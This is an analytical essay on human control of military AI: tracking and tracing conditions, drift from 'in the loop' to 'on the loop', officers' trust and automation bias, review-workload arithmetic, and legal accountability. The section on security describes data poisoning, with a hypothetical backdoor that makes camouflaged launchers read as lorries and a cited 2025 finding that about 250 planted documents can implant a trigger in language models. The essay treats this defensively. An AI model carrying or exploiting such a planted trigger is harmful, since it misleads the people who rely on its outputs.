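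In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly, using two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to people. If the captain would hold fire because an aircraft carries civilians, the system must behave differently when civilians are aboard. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

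Neither condition requires human approval, so a missile defence system could meet both even if nobody approves its shots. A headquarters that rushes through 500 targets might meet neither, even though an officer signs for each one. The standard therefore distinguishes real from nominal control better than the loop labels do, but it is hard to measure. It also does not guarantee lawful conduct, because a drone that hits a petrol station as its operators intended tracks their reasons very well.

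Governments disagree about whether to adopt the standard. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the US delegation to UN talks on autonomous weapons in March 2026 refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The Americans argue that existing law does not require a fixed standard and that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the mission, even between functions of one weapon. They have a point, since a rule suited to bombing buildings would cripple a ship's defences. But a phrase like "good faith" is a problem, because an officer who approves a target in ten seconds may still be acting in good faith.

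Human Rights Watch has campaigned for more than a decade against the loss of meaningful human control. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June, it points out that armed forces are bringing AI into decisions beyond firing itself, including what force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. An officer who approves only the final strike may therefore be accepting an estimate of civilian deaths that software produced.

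In August 2026, Murray, Annett and Giordano proposed another arrangement, with the human above the decision cycle. On the warship, this could mean that the captain decides in the morning which areas to defend, which kinds of aircraft the system may engage and when it must hold fire. The system would then run the cycle within those limits. The captain would apply human understanding early, when there is time to think, which is all that Masakowski's premises strictly require.

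Some context arrives too late to inform a decision made in advance. If the captain allowed the system to fire at any aircraft that came within twenty miles without answering the electronic query, it would shoot down the airliner with the faulty transponder. To prevent this, the captain would have to foresee the problem in the morning or still be able to step in during the afternoon. A person above the cycle therefore has to revise the limits as new information comes in, and with eight minutes' warning, doing so begins to resemble being on the loop.

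The boundaries between these roles also shift over time. Ben Zweibelson, a retired US Army officer who writes on military theory, describes a drift from the human in the loop to the human on the loop. This could happen without anyone ordering it. For example, a crew might approve a system's first hundred recommendations and find them all correct. The commander might then let the system act by itself in the most urgent cases, with an officer watching, and the list of urgent cases might grow over the following months.

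Drones in Ukraine have moved further towards autonomy in similarly small steps. In earlier models, a pilot picked the target and AI took over only for the final approach. In Zaporizhzhia, the operators picked the petrol station and left the rest to the software. Under a general promise to keep people involved, this change would hardly have been noticeable, because people were involved both times. A rule specifying which decision a person must make, and what evidence they must see first, would have been harder to erode unnoticed.

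## Trust, workload and the preparation of leaders

A crew that has found a system right a hundred times will probably check its next recommendation less closely. Masakowski thinks people get into the habit of trusting machines much earlier, by using search engines and smartphones. She writes in the 2020 chapter that people "implicitly trust" that the answers to their searches will be reliable, and that years of such use have shaped what they expect of AI. She cites Russian interference in a US presidential election as an example of how adversaries can exploit this trust.

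Officers use the same phones, so they might well bring the habit into command. But using a search engine is poor preparation for working in a headquarters. Someone who looks up a restaurant finds out the same evening whether the answer was any good, and a bad meal does little harm. An officer who approves a strike may never learn whether the system identified the building correctly.

### Do officers trust AI too much?

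Many officers say they distrust AI. Lushenko (2023) described an experiment conducted in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Each officer read a randomly assigned scenario about a military AI system, then rated their trust in it and their support for it from one to five. In four versions, the system made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. A fifth version, the baseline, specified neither the type of decision nor the type of oversight.

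Trust was 18.8% below the baseline for strategic AI under machine oversight and 10.5% below it under human oversight, so human oversight reduced the shortfall by a little under half. The officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than the other three kinds, and more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they expect it to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, and may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not choose.

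The respondents were a convenience sample, mostly experienced mid-career officers, and Lushenko thinks they may be more sceptical than their juniors. A questionnaire also measures opinions of AI, not how people respond to its recommendations when time is short. In the Army War College wargame of July 2025, a player defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it. Officers who distrust AI in general can still rely on it too much in a particular case.

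Familiarity with AI does not reliably correct this. In 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, some with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew the most. Daily phone use probably puts most people in the middle group, since it makes AI familiar without teaching them how it fails. Lushenko similarly found that officers with more education trusted military AI less.

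### The four marks of trustworthy AI

In chapter 7 of the 2023 NATO report, Masakowski and Sivertsen name four marks of trustworthy AI: validity, security, explainability and responsibility. The warship's identification software would be valid if it could tell airliners from attackers in the waters where the ship sails, and secure if nobody had tampered with it or its data. It would be explainable if the officer could find out why it had labelled an aircraft hostile. Responsibility would require a person to answer for what the software does.

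Montgomery (2019) offers a comparable list in *Trust in the Machine*, a Navy commander's paper for a Naval War College certificate. For Montgomery, trust requires people to perceive a machine's actions as predictable, transparent and traceable. But a system can seem predictable until an enemy interferes with it. Validity and security are better tests in this respect because they depend on the system itself, not on how people perceive it.

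Security is also the mark that an officer at a screen is least able to check. In a hypothetical example, an opponent adds photographs of missile launchers covered with striped tarpaulins to a public collection and labels them as lorries. A contractor trains recognition software on the collection. The software learns to recognise launchers, but also to label anything under a striped tarpaulin as a lorry. None of the test pictures contains such a tarpaulin, so the software passes with 99% accuracy, and officers find it dependable for a year. When war comes, the opponent covers its launchers with striped tarpaulins, and the software identifies them as lorries.

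The officers in this example reasonably based their trust on the system's good record, which is why the attack worked. Another year of successful use would only have made them more confident. They could have discovered the deception by checking the result against a source that did not depend on the same training data, such as a radio intercept or a report from someone on the ground.

Planting such a trigger may take little material. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough for language models of very different sizes. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one might be harder to plant.

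Masakowski recognised in 2020 that allies have to establish whether they can trust the source of their data. If they pool it, as she proposes, one country's poisoned data could mislead the whole alliance, but another country's data might contradict it and expose the problem.

### What explanations do for trust

The evidence for explainability is weaker than one might expect. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study by the University of Massachusetts Lowell and the company SoarTech. The researchers recruited 263 civilians with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon's MTurk. Each participant read short accounts of casualties and chose whom to treat. They then saw a simulated AI decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case, and rated how much they trusted it.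 One group could open an explanation by pressing a button, another saw it automatically and a third got none.

Participants trusted the AI more when its choice matched theirs. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87 (p = 0.02), which would, for example, raise the share of ratings above a given level from 50% to about 65%. Having no explanation multiplied the odds by 0.64, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

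Smith and colleagues' regression does not support their conclusion that explanations help most when people already agree with the AI. Without an explanation, the estimated odds of higher trust fell by about a third when the participant and the AI disagreed, and by about a tenth when they agreed. This difference is the opposite of what they conclude, but it could easily be due to chance.

The firmer result, on agreement, is worrying for command. The researchers deliberately used dilemmas without a right answer, so they measured whether people trusted the AI, not whether they should have. When there is a right answer, trusting an AI because it agrees with you can be dangerous. A captain who has mistaken an airliner for a bomber would be reassured by software that made the same mistake, and might dismiss software that identified the aircraft correctly. The participants were amateurs reading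 text under no real time pressure, so trained officers may behave differently, but nothing in the study suggests that an explanation alone would protect them.

### Four hundred recommendations in an hour

AI could help an officer by reducing cognitive workload, the demand a task makes on attention and memory. Masakowski writes in general terms that AI can "streamline the information pipeline" and manage large volumes of data in a crisis, but she gives no measurements of its effect on the user. Grigsby and colleagues give a fuller account of overload, and of the AI aids that might relieve it, in chapter 6 of the 2023 report.

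Masakowski was interested in operators before she worked on AI and command. Her earlier publications include the chapter *The Impact of Synthetic Virtual Environments on Combat System Design and Operator Performance* in the book *Computing with Instinct*. The US Navy had good reason to care about operator performance. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew, under great stress, reported that it was descending towards them.

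With AI, officers who no longer have to sort reports may have to check recommendations instead. In a hypothetical example, an officer has an hour to review 400 recommendations, or nine seconds each, and 20 are wrong. The officer catches 12 of these and misses 8, but also rejects 19 (5%) of the 380 good ones. The review ends with 27 errors, seven more than if the officer had approved everything unread.

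However, the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. This review prevents 12 bad approvals but causes 19 bad rejections, so it is worthwhile if a bad approval does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a bad rejection. That is surely true of a list of buildings to bomb, because a wrongly rejected ammunition depot can go back on the list tomorrow, while nobody can undo the bombing of a school. In missile defence, the worse mistake may be to reject a correct warning. Montgomery opens her paper with a fictional destroyer in the South China Sea whose captain has set the Aegis system to wait for an operator's permission. By the time the crew sounds the alarm, they have less than five seconds, and the missiles hit the ship.

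Suppose that 100 of the recommendations are based on old pictures or a single sensor, and that these contain 15 of the 20 mistakes. The officer could instead approve the other 300 and spend the hour on these 100. That allows 36 seconds for each, which is long enough to catch 13 of the mistakes while rejecting only 3 good recommendations.

| Approach | Wrong ones approved | Good ones rejected | Wrong outcomes |
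|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Review all 400 for 9 seconds each | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Review the 100 doubtful ones for 36 seconds each | 7 | 3 | 10 |

An officer who takes the first approach out of habit shows automation bias. One who takes the second is equally suspicious of everything. The third comes closest to calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the task warrants. This requires knowing where the system is weak, which general advice to trust AI more or to trust it less does not teach. Even the third approach leaves five mistakes among the 300 recommendations that nobody read. If those five are occupied buildings, the headquarters needs more reviewers or a shorter list. If an enemy has poisoned the training data, the mistakes will probably be among the recommendations that look safe.

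### When nobody can check the answer

Calibrated trust depends on being able to measure how reliable a system is. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an essay from the US Army War College, argues that this is possible for some military uses of AI but not others. If software identifies a vehicle as a tank, people can check the answer and retrain the software if it was wrong. But a plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the AI's reasoning. A commander may therefore not know, even afterwards, whether it was right to trust the AI.

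Pfaff also draws on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. This is doubtful if it means that more reliable systems lead to more errors. If the system in the invented example made only 4 mistakes in 400, an officer who approved everything would get 4 wrong outcomes, fewer than with any approach in the table. The argument is stronger if the few remaining mistakes are especially serious, if an enemy can cause them, or if the system breaks down and nobody remembers how to do the work.

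Pfaff proposes "cognitive fit" as an alternative to reliability. Commanders would ask whether the people and machines together notice what matters, find plausible explanations for it and revise those explanations as events unfold. They would repeat the assessment in every decision cycle to catch when their understanding had begun to diverge from the situation. This might have helped the wargame team notice the flaw in its plan sooner.

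The essay contains no new data, and Pfaff does not say how good a fit is good enough. Pfaff also gives up too early on measuring forecasts. Nobody can check a 70% chance of attack against a single event, but if a system gives that figure a hundred times, about 70 attacks should follow. Analysts could keep such a record for predictions of enemy behaviour. War may offer too few comparable cases, and the enemy may change its methods once it learns they are predictable, but exercises could provide some of the evidence. Plans are harder to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the plan the commander rejected.

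Pfaff compares trust in such a system to trust in one's senses, and observes that a predator only needs to catch enough prey to survive. That standard is reasonable for a headquarters trying to predict an enemy's next move, but poor for choosing targets, where the errors include attacks on civilians.

### Could an officer be court-martialled?

Masakowski left her students' two court-martial questions to policymakers, but existing US military law offers at least the beginning of an answer.

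Officers can commit an offence by disobeying a superior's lawful order or a regulation, or by neglecting their duty. Ignoring a software recommendation is not disobedience in itself, because software is not a superior. It could become an offence if a commander had ordered the crew to follow the system, or if ignoring a clear warning amounted to neglect. Following bad advice is not automatically a crime either, but relying on the computer is no defence for an officer who had reason to doubt it and time to check.

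Courts have also judged commanders who acted on false beliefs. After the Second World War, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated the far north of Norway because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. AI complicates this standard because its output becomes part of the information an officer has. As these systems improve, officers will find it harder to explain why they ignored a correct warning.

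This could push officers towards automation bias even if they are privately sceptical. An officer who wrongly overrides the system leaves a record showing that its recommendation was right, while one who approves a bad recommendation can use the same record as an excuse. If investigators ask for reasons only when an officer disagrees with the AI, agreeing will be safer for the officer's career, whatever the consequences for the people affected by the decision.

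A fairer rule would judge both decisions by the checks the officer made, given the time and information available. In the invented review, no one could reasonably blame the officer for missing a particular mistake in nine seconds. The commander who demanded 400 decisions in an hour would face harder questions. Past cases suggest that prosecution is not the most likely outcome. The Navy, for example, court-martialled nobody over the *Vincennes*.

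### What Masakowski asks of leaders

Masakowski urges organisations to understand their problem before they buy AI. She also asks nations to develop doctrine, policies, rules of engagement, and legal and ethical practices for AI, and to build these into their mission plans. She wants them to wargame the worst cases, including an adversary's use of AI against civilian society, but warns in the preface that such games are often limited by their designers' personal experience. The roadmap in chapter 14 of the 2023 report she co-edited also calls for training.

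These are sensible demands, and others have since repeated several of them. Lushenko also asks for doctrine on how to use AI in different domains and at different levels of command. He calls for more testing, and for military colleges to teach the merits and limits of AI. But Masakowski's advice is too general for an officer to know where to start. Her chapter does not specify what a commander must be able to do before using a system, how many recommendations one person may review, or who decides that a system is no longer fit for use.

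Current guidance fills some of these gaps. The JAPCC handbook's warning about conditions unlike the training data gives commanders reason to ask, before an operation, where a system's training data came from and how that place differs from where they will use it. A 2024 report on automation bias from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gave more specific guidance about people. It recommended qualification standards for users, consistent design of screens and controls, and regular reviews of whether an organisation's policies still suit the technology.

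The CSET researchers compared the US Army's Patriot air defence system with the Navy's Aegis. The Army relied heavily on the machine, while the Navy's doctrine and training put more weight on the operator's judgment. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, a Patriot crew accepted their system's mistaken classification of a British Tornado jet as a missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. The *Vincennes* was an Aegis ship, so the Navy's approach does not rule out such errors. Still, the comparison supports Masakowski's view that doctrine matters as much as the technology, and it gives policymakers two doctrines to examine.

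Her advice lacks a test, and her worst-case wargames could provide one. Organisers could plant 20 wrong recommendations among 400, as in the invented example, and count the mistakes the officers miss and the good recommendations they reject. They could then repeat this with half the time, or after a long run of correct recommendations, and see how the numbers change. This would give a commander some idea of how many recommendations one officer can review before checking does more harm than good.
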